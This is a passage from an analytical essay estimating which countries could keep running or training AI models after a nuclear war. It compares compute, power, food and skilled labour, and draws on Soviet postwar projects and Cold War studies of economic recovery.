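Australia is a military ally of the United States and hosts joint facilities, including Pine Gap, a satellite ground station in the central desert. Jehn and colleagues note that the alliance might raise Australia's risk of attack. When Walker asked whether gigawatt data centers would become targets too, Egan answered that they would add no particularly new risk because Pine Gap is already a target. That answer seems to understate the danger, because a strike on Australia's largest AI cluster would remove most of the country's chances of training large models, while a strike on a remote base would leave its cities and data centers standing.

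Egan suggested spacing the clusters about 10 km apart, with solar panels between them and fast cables connecting them. If a warhead can destroy data centers within 5 km, an attacker would need roughly one warhead per cluster. The power supply is the weak point, because a severe nuclear winter would eliminate much of the solar output for years.

A high-altitude burst is more worrying. The electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from one explosion could cover an area the size of Australia. Boyd has warned that an EMP aimed at Australia would probably affect New Zealand as well. The pulse would be weaker there, but New Zealand has little ability to replace failed grid controllers.

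Refugees could add to the strain, although they might include the engineers Australia lacked. In Boyd and Wilson's 150 Tg case, Indonesia and the Philippines together lack food for about 105 million people, more than Australia's entire surplus could feed. Few of those people could cross the sea without fuel, but Australia could still quickly use up its surplus by sending food to its neighbors.

Food, fuel and medicine would surely take priority over AI. Competition for electricity might be mild, because data centers use only about 2% of Australia's grid power, according to the United States Studies Centre, and export industries that shut down would free more than that. Skilled workers would be harder to find, because water utilities and power stations would need the same electricians and control engineers as data centers.

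### A possible sequence

Nobody has published a timetable for AI work in either country after a war, so the following is inference. It assumes that no warheads hit their cities and that their governments survive.

People could run existing models within weeks. If the grid stayed up, owners of local servers could keep running models with little interruption, but people would lose access to models hosted in America. Fifty thousand H100s could run about 3,000 copies of a trillion-parameter open model on 16 chips each, enough to advise every hospital, power company and farming district in Australia. New Zealand could run a few dozen copies if someone had saved the weights before the cables failed. After an EMP, both countries might have only a few generator-powered servers for several months.

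Australia could train a new model in perhaps one to three years. The training run might take only a couple of months if 10,000 H100s were in one place and the model was about as large as GPT-4. Most of the time would go to persuading or forcing several owners to give up their chips, rebuilding the network around them, and finding people who could be spared from other work. A severe winter or a damaged grid could stretch the total to five years or more. Tasmania would be a good site, since it has hydropower, farmland and a cool climate, and Jehn and colleagues describe it as a possible refuge within a refuge. New Zealand would do better to adapt existing models, or to offer its spare hydropower to a joint project with Australia.

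With its present chips, Australia would need at least four years to complete a frontier training run as large as those of late 2026. Even with the first building at Western Downs full, a run of that size would take about 21 months and leave no capacity for experiments. Australia would eventually have to import chips.

Australia would at least have coal, gas and food to sell. Japan and South Korea already buy all three, and would want them even more in a decade of cold and food shortages. South Korea also supplies some of New Zealand's fuel and makes memory for AI chips, so its survival would ease shortages of both. If Japan and South Korea kept their factories and the sea routes stayed open, Australia might take part in a return to frontier AI development within about ten years. If the factories were destroyed, Australia would probably have to wait decades for someone to rebuild the chip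 industry, while its own chips slowly wore out.

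## Brazil, India, Malaysia and the Gulf states

Brazil, like Australia and New Zealand, could feed itself after a nuclear war but would soon need chips from elsewhere. Malaysia and the Gulf states have access to more AI chips but import much of their food, while India has millions of engineers but little food to spare. None of these places makes advanced AI chips. Liu and Turobov found that companies based in South America, Southeast Asia and the Gulf often supply only one or two of the AI supply chain's 14 layers. Brazil, India, Malaysia and the Gulf states could each run existing models without help, but developing frontier models again would depend on trade.

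### Brazil and Argentina

Brazilian farmers harvested about 170 million tonnes of soybeans and 140 million tonnes of maize in the 2024–25 season. Soybeans contain about 4,400 kilocalories per kg and maize about 3,600. For 213 million people, the two crops come to

(170 × 10⁹ × 4,400 + 140 × 10⁹ × 3,600) ÷ (213 × 10⁶ × 365) ≈ 16,000 kilocalories per person per day.

People need about 2,200 kilocalories a day, so Brazil's harvests could shrink by 86% and still provide enough calories for everyone in the country. The real margin is smaller, because Brazil imports about 85% of its fertilizer and its tropical crop varieties tolerate cold poorly. Still, few countries could survive such a bad run of harvests.

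Hydropower supplies more than half of Brazil's electricity. The Itaipu dam, shared with Paraguay, can generate 14 gigawatts, almost half the power capacity of the world's AI data centers. Drought is the main risk. Low reservoirs forced Brazil to ration electricity in 2001, and a nuclear winter would reduce rainfall for years. But a 100-megawatt training site would need less than 1% of Itaipu's capacity. Brazil also produces more crude oil than it uses, and many of its cars run on sugarcane ethanol, so its shortage of liquid fuel would be less severe than Australia's.

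Brazil seems to have few AI chips, partly because import taxes have made servers expensive, although nobody appears to have published a count. The oil company Petrobras owns one of the larger known clusters, which has 2,016 A100 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about as many H800s in under two months. The Petrobras chips are about a third as fast, so the same training run would take six months or more on them.

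About two million Brazilians work in information and communications technology, and Brazil's engineers build airliners and large electrical transformers. Its state chip company, CEITEC, makes only simple chips, such as those in identification tags. A chip shortage is therefore the most likely reason AI development in Brazil would stop. Brazilians could run existing models almost at once and might train modest new ones within a year or two, but they would have to import hardware to go further.

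Argentina has even fewer chips than Brazil, but it would make a good partner. It could feed its people even in a severe nuclear winter, and it grows the wheat that Brazil normally imports. It also has large gas fields and a state company, INVAP, that builds satellites and research reactors. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a 500-megawatt data center in Argentina. The letter is only an early step, but a completed data center would change the outlook for both countries.

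### India

India harvested about 357 million tonnes of grain and pulses in 2024–25. This harvest contains about as much food energy as Brazil's soybeans and maize, but divided among India's 1.46 billion people it provides only 2,300 kilocalories per person per day. Milk, sugar, oil and vegetables add to this. The government also held around 90 million tonnes of rice and wheat in mid-2025, equal to about a quarter of the annual harvest. Those stocks could cover one bad year but not several. Cooler land would also weaken the monsoon that waters many of the crops.

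Electricity would be less of a problem. India mines more than a billion tonnes of coal a year and gets roughly three quarters of its electricity from coal. Soot in the stratosphere would not reduce the output of coal plants. Peak demand is around 250 gigawatts, and a large training site would use well under 1% of that.

India's main public AI program is small by the standards of the leading companies, with a budget of $1.25 billion over five years, according to ORF Middle East. By the end of 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 AI processors across many commercial sites. Private companies have more and plan gigawatt campuses, but construction can be slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai that opened six years after the land purchase. Its financial model ranks India fifth of ten countries as a place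 to build, and second if India could build a year faster. An emergency government could waive permits, but a shortage of transformers or chips would still slow construction.

India's greatest asset is its technology workforce of around 5.8 million people. By a common estimate, India also has a fifth of the world's chip designers. They mostly design for foreign companies, which send the designs to Taiwanese fabs. Tata Electronics is building India's first large commercial fab, at Dholera in Gujarat, with technology from the Taiwanese company PSMC. Tata plans to process up to 50,000 wafers a month there, using 28-nanometer and older processes.

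Chips that old could still be useful. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was a 28-nanometer AI chip that did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so about 22 of them match one H100 on paper. A wafer has room for about 177. If half of them worked, 10,000 wafers would provide

10,000 × 88 ÷ 22 = 40,000 H100-equivalents.

These chips could run models but not train them, and their memory was about a hundred times slower than an H100's. The fab would also need foreign machines, chemicals and advice, and a war over Taiwan could cut off PSMC's help when India most needed it.

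All of this assumes India stays out of the war. It has nuclear weapons, as do its neighbors Pakistan and China, and it has fought both. A war between the United States and Russia might not spread to India, but one that involved China would be much more dangerous for it. If India escaped attack, a food shortage would be the shortage most likely to stop its AI work, because even a moderate amount of soot would leave hundreds of millions of people hungry. In a mild nuclear winter, India would be one of the likelier countries to train new models, and a lack of chips would limit it more than a lack of food.

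### Malaysia

A single data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has far more AI compute than Australia probably does. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts its capacity at 584,000 H100-equivalents, with 473 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $17.9 billion. That is about 8% of all the AI compute outside the United States and China. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, a training run the size of the largest in late 2026 would take

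5 × 10²⁷ ÷ (584,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 250 days.

No other site in these candidate countries seems to come close. But faults would make a run that large very hard. If most of the chips are Nvidia B300s, the site has about 230,000 of them. At the fault rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a run on all of them would stop every 13 minutes. Meta lost about 18 minutes to each stop, so the run would never progress. The leading companies have presumably learned to recover faster, but survivors would need those companies' software and some of their engineers to do the same. Without them, operators could train smaller models on groups of perhaps 20,000 chips.

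Malaysia might not have the AI researchers it would need. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) lists limited domestic value added and doubtful long-term employment among the weaknesses of the country's data center industry. Local staff know how to run the buildings, but foreign customers do most of the computing. Singapore, across a narrow strait, has more AI researchers and could supply a team.

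It is also unclear who controls the chips. Epoch AI lists the Johor site's chip owner as unknown, and Chinese companies rent a lot of computing in the region. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), server makers told buyers in November that Nvidia was blocking their orders because of new American rules meant to end such rentals. If the stoppage lasts, Malaysia will have fewer chips at the start of a war than its construction plans imply. In a war between the United States and China, military planners on both sides might also be interested in a site full of American chips that served Chinese companies.

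Some chips sold to Malaysia may not be in the country. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern consistent with smuggling. This problem is less likely to distort the Johor estimate because it relies partly on satellite images of the site's cooling equipment.

Data centers used a record 9.3% of Malaysia's electricity in one week of August, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) gives an official forecast of 11% for 2027. Data centers in Johor cannot use much of the hydropower from Sarawak, on Borneo, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). They depend on gas and on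 coal imported mostly from nearby Indonesia. After a war, idle factories would free some of that power for data centers, as long as coal shipments continued.

Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing, mostly around Penang. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that the American toolmaker Lam Research is building a lot of manufacturing capacity in Malaysia, and that its competitors Applied Materials and KLA make equipment in Singapore. The region therefore has more of the chip industry than Australia or Brazil. But its packaging plants rely on wafers from abroad and its tool plants on imported parts, so they would soon run out of work if those imports stopped.

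A lack of food is more likely to stop AI development in Malaysia than a lack of any other input. The country grows only enough rice to give each of its 34 million people about 430 kilocalories a day. It also makes 20 million tonnes of palm oil a year, equal to 14,000 kilocalories per person per day, but people cannot live on oil alone. Malaysia would have to trade most of the oil for rice and wheat, and neighbors who expected their own harvests to fail might refuse to sell.

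### The Gulf states

The six Arab monarchies on the Persian Gulf have the cheapest fuel and the least food of any candidate. In November 2025 the United States approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Microsoft had separate permission for its Emirati data centers. These approvals total about 200,000 H100-equivalents, though approval does not guarantee delivery. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) describes plans for more than one gigawatt at Stargate UAE, and eventually five. One gigawatt would support well over 600,000 H100-equivalents.

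Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the Iran war, a large data center in the UAE took about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and by one estimate the price of insurance against attack rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

Gas and oil provide nearly all of the Gulf states' electricity, and a nuclear plant supplies about a quarter of the UAE's. Fuel would not run out, and soot would have little effect on these plants. But the people who run them might leave, because foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the UAE's population and many would want to go home. The UAE has some experienced AI researchers. In 2023 an institute in Abu Dhabi trained the open-weight model Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. The Gulf states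 make hardly any chips or electronics.

Cheap energy gives a country only a small advantage in AI computing. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared the cost of AI computing in 85 countries and found that it differed by only 12% to 20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and its price is about the same everywhere. After a war, nobody could buy new chips at a normal price, so the Gulf's gas would be valuable for AI only if the region already had chips or could import them.

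The Gulf states import around 85% of their food, which makes it the input most likely to stop them. Feeding 60 million people entirely on imported grain would take

60 × 10⁶ × 2,200 × 365 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 14 billion kg,

or 14 million tonnes a year. At 60,000 tonnes a ship, that is four or five ships a week. Most of the region's ports are inside the Strait of Hormuz, which the Iran war closed to nearly all shipping in the spring of 2026. Drinking water could fail sooner still if attacks or an EMP stopped the plants that make it from seawater.

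The Gulf states are also unlikely to stay out of a war between major powers. The United States has major bases in Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran has already attacked American data centers there. The Gulf states could easily run existing models for as long as food shipments arrived, but they seem unreliable for any project that takes years.

### A map of places suited to recovery

A university student compared areas of land instead of countries in a study posted on an internet forum. The student scored every part of the world's land from one to six on each of five measures and added the scores. Places scored well if they had an average temperature of 11 to 15°C, the range in which most people have lived, and could yield a lot of calories. The other measures were the potential for 13 kinds of mining and energy production, distance to fresh water, and natural hazards such as floods and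 earthquakes. The student counted recovery as complete when survivors could develop a space program.

A statistical test found 218 clusters of high-scoring land. The ten largest are in the eastern United States, the Pampas of Argentina and Uruguay, southeastern Australia, the North China Plain, the Sichuan Basin, western France, the South African Highveld, the North Caucasus, the upper Paraná region of Brazil and Paraguay, and the plain around Hungary.

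For nuclear war, the student considered which clusters would probably escape attack, but did not simulate any attacks. Five of the ten are in countries with nuclear weapons, and a sixth is in Hungary, a NATO member. The other four are in the Southern Hemisphere, which should also cool less. The student thought Australia's alliances put it at greater risk than South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, which are members or observers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the great power blocs.

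Non-alignment is weak evidence that a country would be safe in a nuclear war. India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement and later built nuclear weapons, while Brazil and Argentina belong to a 1947 mutual defense treaty with the United States. Distance from likely targets is a better reason to expect South America to be spared.

The results support the case for Brazil and Argentina. The Brazilian cluster is particularly promising for AI because its region has farmland, water and a huge supply of electricity from the Itaipu dam. India has only small clusters, and neither Malaysia nor the Gulf has one among the ten largest. The map probably understates Malaysia's potential, because it favors places with a mild climate today. A nuclear winter would make many of those places too cold to farm and leave the tropics among the warmest land.

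The study left out population, institutions, factories and power stations because these can change quickly, so its map would not count Johor's half a million H100-equivalents. Leaving them out makes sense for a recovery that takes centuries, but for AI development within 20 years, the existing engineers, ports and chips matter more than the natural quality of the land.

### If parts of Japan, South Korea or Europe survived

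Japan, South Korea and Europe have little AI compute but most of the chipmaking skill outside Taiwan and the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union has less than 5% of AI compute, and they know of no major working concentration of AI chips in South Korea. The fabs, toolmakers and materials companies in these places would matter far more than the data centers.

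AI development would probably benefit most if South Korea were spared. It makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and it also makes advanced processors at Samsung's EUV fabs. Only Taiwan also has leading processor fabs, memory fabs and packaging so close together. If South Korea survived with its trade intact, it might make complete AI chips within a few years of the loss of Taiwan's chip industry. But it hosts American forces, borders North Korea and imports most of its food and fuel.

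The Netherlands and Germany would matter more in the long run, because a surviving Korean fab would eventually need new EUV parts from ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf. Both countries are in NATO, and Germany is believed to host American nuclear weapons, so neither would be likely to survive a war with Russia intact.

Hokkaido and Ireland are less obvious places that could also be important, because either could preserve valuable equipment and people. Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, normally grows about twice the calories its people eat, and the Japanese company Rapidus is developing 2-nanometer chips there. Ireland is outside NATO, exports large amounts of beef and dairy products, and has an Intel fab with EUV machines. But both are so far north that their farming would fail in a severe nuclear winter.

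Surviving chipmakers would still need energy. Epoch AI reports that Japan and South Korea each get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, which they import by ship. Chipmakers could outbid almost anyone for fuel in peacetime, but after a nuclear war a government might not let them do so while its citizens were cold and hungry.

### How the survivors could supply each other

The table assumes no warheads hit the places listed. Several chip figures are guesses, and the last column is a judgment about a severe winter, when food matters most.

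| | AI compute (H100-equivalents) | Electricity | Chips and electronics | Technical workforce | Food | Most likely to stop AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50,000–100,000 (guess) | Coal and gas | Research and specialist chips | Good but small | Large surplus | Chips |
| New Zealand | A few thousand at most (guess) | Rivers and underground heat | Almost none | Small | Surplus | Chips |
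| Brazil | No public count, probably few | Rivers, some gas | Simple chips, transformers | About 2 million | Large surplus in normal years | Chips |
| India | Tens of thousands or more | Its own coal | New fab for older chips | About 5.8 million | Just enough in normal years | Food |
| Malaysia | 584,000 at one site | Gas and imported coal | Packaging and testing | Few with training experience | Imports much of it | Food |
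| Gulf states | About 200,000 approved | Their own gas and oil | Almost none | Small, mostly foreign | Imports about 85% | Food |

Chips and food are mostly in different places, which gives these countries a strong reason to trade. Malaysia and Australia look like the best pair. Australia has wheat and coal, and even in a severe nuclear winter its surplus could feed more than twice Malaysia's population. Malaysia has chips and makes urea, which Australia has run short of before. The voyage takes about a week. Australian researchers could also use the Johor site remotely if the undersea cables still worked.

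Brazil and the Gulf states could also solve each other's biggest problems. The 14 million tonnes of grain the Gulf needs would be less than 5% of Brazil's normal soybean and maize harvest. In return, Gulf factories could use natural gas to make urea and send it to Brazil, where farmers need it to keep their yields up. Brazil would also have the electricity to run chips if it could get them.

Chips are easier to move than food. In Nvidia's current racks, 100,000 H100-equivalents weigh about 800 tonnes, while a single grain ship carries 60,000 tonnes. It might therefore make more sense to send Malaysian or Gulf chips to Brazil, where dams could power them, than to ship food to Malaysia or the Gulf for many years. Brazil would have to build cooling and power connections, which could take a year or two. It would also need the sellers' trust, since a country that gave up its chips would have little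 left to bargain with if Brazil stopped sending grain.

India is too large for others to feed. A 20% loss of its harvest would be about 70 million tonnes, five times the Gulf's entire need. But India could send engineers, medicines and machine parts to countries with more chips, and the engineers could make up for the shortage of skilled workers in Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf.

All this would take ships, fuel, working ports and a way to pay. Barter could replace banks for a few large deals, but a data center needs thousands of small parts, and bartering for each one separately would be very slow.

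With this trade, a group such as Australia, Malaysia and Singapore could probably train substantial new models within a few years. To return to the frontier, it would also need new chips. It would have to supply South Korea, Japan or the surviving parts of Europe with food, fuel and Qatari helium for their fabs, in exchange for a share of the chips they made. If none of those chipmakers survived, India's older fabs would be the nearest substitute, and the group would train models on a shrinking stock of pre-war chips for a decade or more.

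## The Soviet Union's bomb and first computer after 1945

Any country that restarted AI development after a nuclear war would have to build demanding technology while poor and short of people. The Soviet Union did something similar after the Second World War. It tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and by the end of 1951 a small group near Kyiv had a computer fully operating. That speed is encouraging, but it depended on conditions that might not exist after a nuclear war.

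### What the Soviet Union had lost

The usual estimate of Soviet war deaths is about 27 million, or about one person in seven. Meduza's *27 million lives lost* (2025) explains that researchers started from a population of 196.7 million in mid-1941 and calculated how many people were missing after the war, because nobody had kept good records in the occupied regions. Harrison's *Patriotic War, 1941 to 1945* (2006) gives a total of 25 million.

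The war also destroyed 31,850 industrial sites and 6 million buildings that had housed 25 million people, according to Weapons and Warfare's *WWII Soviet War Losses* (2008). Officially, the country lost a third of its prewar wealth. The average survivor would then have had

(1 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.14) ≈ 78%

as much wealth as the average person before the war. The official loss may be too high, since the Soviet government was claiming reparations.

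Most of the damage was in the west. Prosecutors at Nuremberg named Kyiv among the cities that suffered most, according to a transcript from PHDN. German armies never reached the Urals or Siberia, and in 1941 the Soviet government moved more than a thousand factories east.

### Four years from Hiroshima to a Soviet test

The Soviet Union had run a small atomic program since 1943. Oleynikov (2000) found no mention of a German atomic threat in the published documents from the program's early years, though there are indirect hints of concern. The program became urgent only when the United States used the bomb.

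Much of the labor was forced. According to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, 2,295 prisoners were working for a uranium mining enterprise in Central Asia by August 1945. The secret police had searched other labor camps for geologists, chemists and mechanics to send there. American intelligence estimated in 1950 that the whole project employed at least 330,000 people, most of them in mining. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* suggests that forced labor may explain the project's speed better than espionage.

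The Soviet government put the bomb ahead of civilian needs. It greatly increased spending on science in 1946, the year a famine began that killed at least a million people by most estimates. Holloway, in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, describes how the rush to build the bomb also harmed workers' health and the environment.

The Soviet Union took uranium, equipment and scientists from Germany. *Soviet atomic bomb project*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that a Soviet task force competed with the Western Allies to capture them. The task force found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds, which probably saved the bomb project about a year because the Soviet Union had little uranium of its own.

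Spies, most notably the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb. Restricted Data's *Rare photos of the Soviet bomb project* (2012) shows Soviet drawings with labels in English and then in Russian. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project one or two years.

Even so, the Soviet Union took longer than the United States, which had needed about three years and had no design to copy. The slow part was producing the fissile material, which required mines and reactors as well as stolen plans. According to the Nuclear Museum, the first Soviet production reactor did not work properly until the fall of 1948, less than a year before the test. Survivors of a nuclear war would be in a similar position, with plenty of research papers and model weights but few factories.

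### A computer in a damaged monastery

Sergei Lebedev, an electrical engineer, moved to Kyiv in 1946 and assembled a group of 20 to 30 people. Many had trained as radio engineers before the war interrupted their studies or careers. In early 1949 they began building a computer called MESM ("small electronic calculating machine") in a former monastery outside the city. The war had badly damaged the building, and no paved road led to it. Heat, electricity and telephones were unreliable, and Soviet vacuum tubes often arrived late or didn't work well.

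MESM solved its first simple problem on 6 November 1950 and entered full operation in December 1951. It had about 6,000 tubes and performed 50 operations per second. According to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010), the American ENIAC, announced in 1946, had 18,000 tubes and performed about 1,000 operations per second. But MESM had a more modern design. It stored its program in memory, so operators could give it a new task without rewiring it. Britain's EDSAC, which also stored its program, had first run in May 1949, so Lebedev's team was about 18 months behind in design and much further behind in speed.

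MESM was slow but still valuable to scientists who had no other computer. In 1952 they used it for secret calculations on rockets and nuclear weapons, according to Tarasova (2011).

MESM was not a copy of a foreign machine, though nobody knows how much Lebedev had learned about British and American work. It also had little of the official support that the bomb project received. Malinovsky, who worked in Lebedev's former laboratory, recounts that a senior Ukrainian party official looked at MESM, said "Sorcery!" and left. By his account, only modest help followed. Lebedev remembered that "every small issue became a big problem" and credited a well-connected mathematician, Mikhail Lavrentiev, with protecting the work. After Lavrentiev wrote to Stalin about computers, the government put him in charge of a Moscow institute, and he brought Lebedev there to build a larger machine, BESM.

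BESM was ready by 1953, but it ran at only about 1,000 operations per second because Lebedev could not get enough cathode-ray tubes for its memory. A rival project was receiving most of them. In 1954, BESM beat the rival machine in a direct comparison. Lebedev then got his tubes, and BESM's speed rose to 7,000 or 8,000 operations per second. A similar shortage of memory now limits Huawei's AI chips.

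Soviet engineers stayed fairly close to the Americans until the late 1960s, while military needs drove computing in both countries. Then American businesses began buying computers in large numbers, which paid for faster progress, and the gap widened. The Soviet government eventually decided to copy IBM's designs. A determined state could nearly catch up, but only until it had to compete with a much larger commercial industry.

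### How chipmaking after a nuclear war would compare

In 1945 the Soviet state had won the war, controlled its territory, and could send people, metals and food wherever it wanted. A government that had just lost its capital and its power grid could not. Brazil or Australia might still have a functioning government, but probably not one able or willing to starve its citizens for a technical project. Forced labor would be much less useful in a chip factory than in a mine, because one careless step can ruin months of work.

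The Soviet bomb project had a large undamaged industrial region in the Urals, and its main plutonium plant was near Chelyabinsk. Chipmaking has no comparably safe region, because nuclear strikes, famine, or both could affect all the main places where chips are made.

Like the Soviets, survivors would have the advantage of knowing that the technology works, so they would not need to find out whether EUV lithography or large language models were possible. They might also have working machines to take apart, though they would need experienced engineers as much as technical drawings.

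Neither Soviet project needed a supply chain like the one behind modern AI chips. Lebedev's computer needed 6,000 tubes of types that radio factories could already make. One H100 chip contains 80 billion transistors, and ASML, which makes the lithography machines used to produce such chips, has thousands of suppliers. The bomb needed a huge industry, but only to produce a few kilograms of plutonium for the first test, whereas an AI developer needs thousands of good chips and replacements for those that fail.

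The Soviet Union rebuilt in a normal climate. Its postwar famine followed a bad harvest and eased within about two years, whereas a severe nuclear winter could ruin harvests for a decade. Factories abroad were also still working, and engineers used American generators when they restarted the wrecked Dnieper dam in 1947. MESM, the first Soviet computer, is therefore a good precedent for a small team getting old hardware to run a model or train a modest one. The bomb project, which took a superpower's resources, is a better comparison for rebuilding a chip industry.

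### The race between production and stocks

According to *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* (Greene, Stokley and Christian, 1979), the American civil defense agency spent over $17 million between 1963 and 1973 studying whether the US economy could recover from a nuclear attack, and produced 369 reports.

The economist Sidney Winter identified the central issue at RAND, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, asked when a damaged economy could support its people and also maintain its factories. Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, gives Winter's condition for just breaking even:

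L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R.

L is the number of workers and K is the capital they have, meaning factories, machines and buildings. Output per worker, f, rises with capital per worker. Output has to cover each worker's basic needs (c), replace the share of capital that wears out (d), and meet fixed commitments such as defense (R).

Some invented numbers show how much depends on stocks. Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of goods a year, people and government need 30 units, and 10% of the capital wears out. Production breaks even when

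0.4K = 30 + 0.1K, or K = 100.

If only 80 units of capital survive, they produce 32 units of output. People consume 30, which leaves 2 to replace the 8 units of capital that wore out, so capital falls to 74. The next year's output is less than people need, and the decline speeds up. But if the same factories survive along with warehouses that hold enough to cover everyone's needs for a year, all 32 units of output can go into rebuilding, and capital rises to 104.

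*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Senate, also describes a race to restore production before stocks run out. The agency expected conditions to get worse before they improved, and judged that a failure to recover could do as much damage as the attack. In the chapter on an all-out attack, it warned that the United States might fall to "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages."

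The outcome depended heavily on the targets. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the country to restore production and remain self-sufficient after a counterforce attack. But it found that an attack on oil refineries with only ten missiles would leave the country short of fuel for years.

The agency thought organization would be a bigger problem than equipment. Workers would not leave home if they expected looters. Owners might hide supplies for fear that the government would confiscate them, making it impossible to list what had survived. These problems would affect AI too, since a government could not combine scattered chips into one training cluster if their owners denied having them.

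### Hirshleifer's case for recovery

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied historical disasters for the Air Force in 1963 and found no support for the popular idea that survivors descend into savagery, according to Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023). In *Economic Recovery* (1965), he expected hardship after a nuclear war but saw no historical reason for pessimism about eventual recovery.

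Hamburg was one of Hirshleifer's examples. In a later article for Econlib, he wrote that air raids in 1943 destroyed about half of the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of those at risk. Main rail services resumed within days, and within a few months the city had regained 80% of its former productivity.

But Hamburg could get help from the rest of Germany, and Hirshleifer recognized that a disaster affecting a whole society is different. In Russia's civil war and the years around it, industrial output fell to 20% of its prewar level, and Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people. He blamed the collapse on the attempt to abolish markets. When a government holds food prices down or seizes crops, farmers send less to the cities, workers leave to look for food, and factories produce less for farmers to buy. The economy began to recover almost as soon as the government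 allowed trade again in 1921.

Hirshleifer concluded that recovery depends on restoring property rights and markets. The Soviet bomb fits this view poorly, because the state built it with orders and prison labor. A government can force one project through in a ruined economy, though it does terrible harm to everyone else. Advanced chipmaking depends on so many companies that restoring property rights and markets would probably work better for it than the Soviet method.

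### Why the models disagreed

Early computer models mostly supported the optimists. In a 1958 RAND study that Hill reviews, an attack destroys the 50 largest American metropolitan areas and more than half of the country's manufacturing. A year later, output is 56% of its pre-attack level. After ten years it is 89% or 128%, depending on how much people give up in the first five years to pay for new machinery.

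These models added up what survived and assumed that people could organize it. Changing a single assumption could also reverse their results. In a 1965 study, 82% of industrial capacity survived one attack and 68% survived a heavier one. Usable output was zero in both cases if every industry needed all its usual inputs, but most of the surviving capacity still worked if factories could do without some of them.

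*Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987) reached the gloomiest result. Its model, which the government's emergency agency had commissioned, let shortages worsen one another and did not assume that the economy would return to steady growth. It found that an attack with 1% to 2% of the Soviet arsenal, aimed at fuel supplies and ports, could starve most Americans and leave the rest living at near-medieval levels for decades. Sastry and colleagues called their results suggestive and warned that the model was better at showing trends than exact figures.

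None of these studies settles the argument. Greene and colleagues found no single obstacle that would rule out recovery and no way to prove that it would happen. Civil defense agencies had an interest in hopeful answers, while Sastry's group hoped to show how few weapons would be enough for deterrence. Hill adds that most studies left out foreign trade, although many countries might be undamaged. This makes them too pessimistic about the world as a whole. The Office of Technology Assessment also assumed no major ecological damage in its account of recovery, so it did not allow for a nuclear winter.

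The 1965 result may be the most useful for AI. Farming and basic repairs allow many substitutions, so they could recover even if many inputs were missing. Advanced chipmaking is much closer to the case in which one missing input stops production. A country could therefore feed itself and run a power grid years before it could make a modern AI chip.

If the countries outside the United States and China had AI chips equivalent to 7 million H100s and lost 9% a year, they would need the equivalent of 630,000 new H100s in the first year to keep that stock from shrinking. That is about 70% of what Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Failing to replace all the lost chips would be less dangerous than running out of food. Hungry workers produce less food, which worsens the shortage, but a country with fewer AI chips can still grow wheat, repair its grid and try again to build a fab.

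## Published estimates of the delay

Hardly anyone has studied how long a nuclear war would delay AI. The most complete published estimate gives the probability that a war would delay AI past a given date, but not the length of the delay. Cold War economists studied the related question of whether a bombed country could feed itself and rebuild its factories.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work by 2043 for $25 an hour or less. They called such a system transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They multiplied the probabilities they gave to ten things that would have to go right, one of which was that no war would derail the work.

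### The chance of missing a 2043 deadline

For a nuclear war between great powers, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated

10% chance of the war × 70% chance that it delays AI past 2043 = 7%.

For severe war of any kind, they estimated

40% × 75% = 30%.

The 10% is a compromise between forecasts that differ widely. In a forecasting tournament, about 30 experts and successful forecasters gave a median 2% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the 2% as a lower bound, because a war could delay AI while killing fewer people.

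Most of the 40% comes from Taiwan. In 2021 six forecasters with strong records gave a median 14% chance that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 15 years is

1 − (1 − 0.14)³ ≈ 36%.

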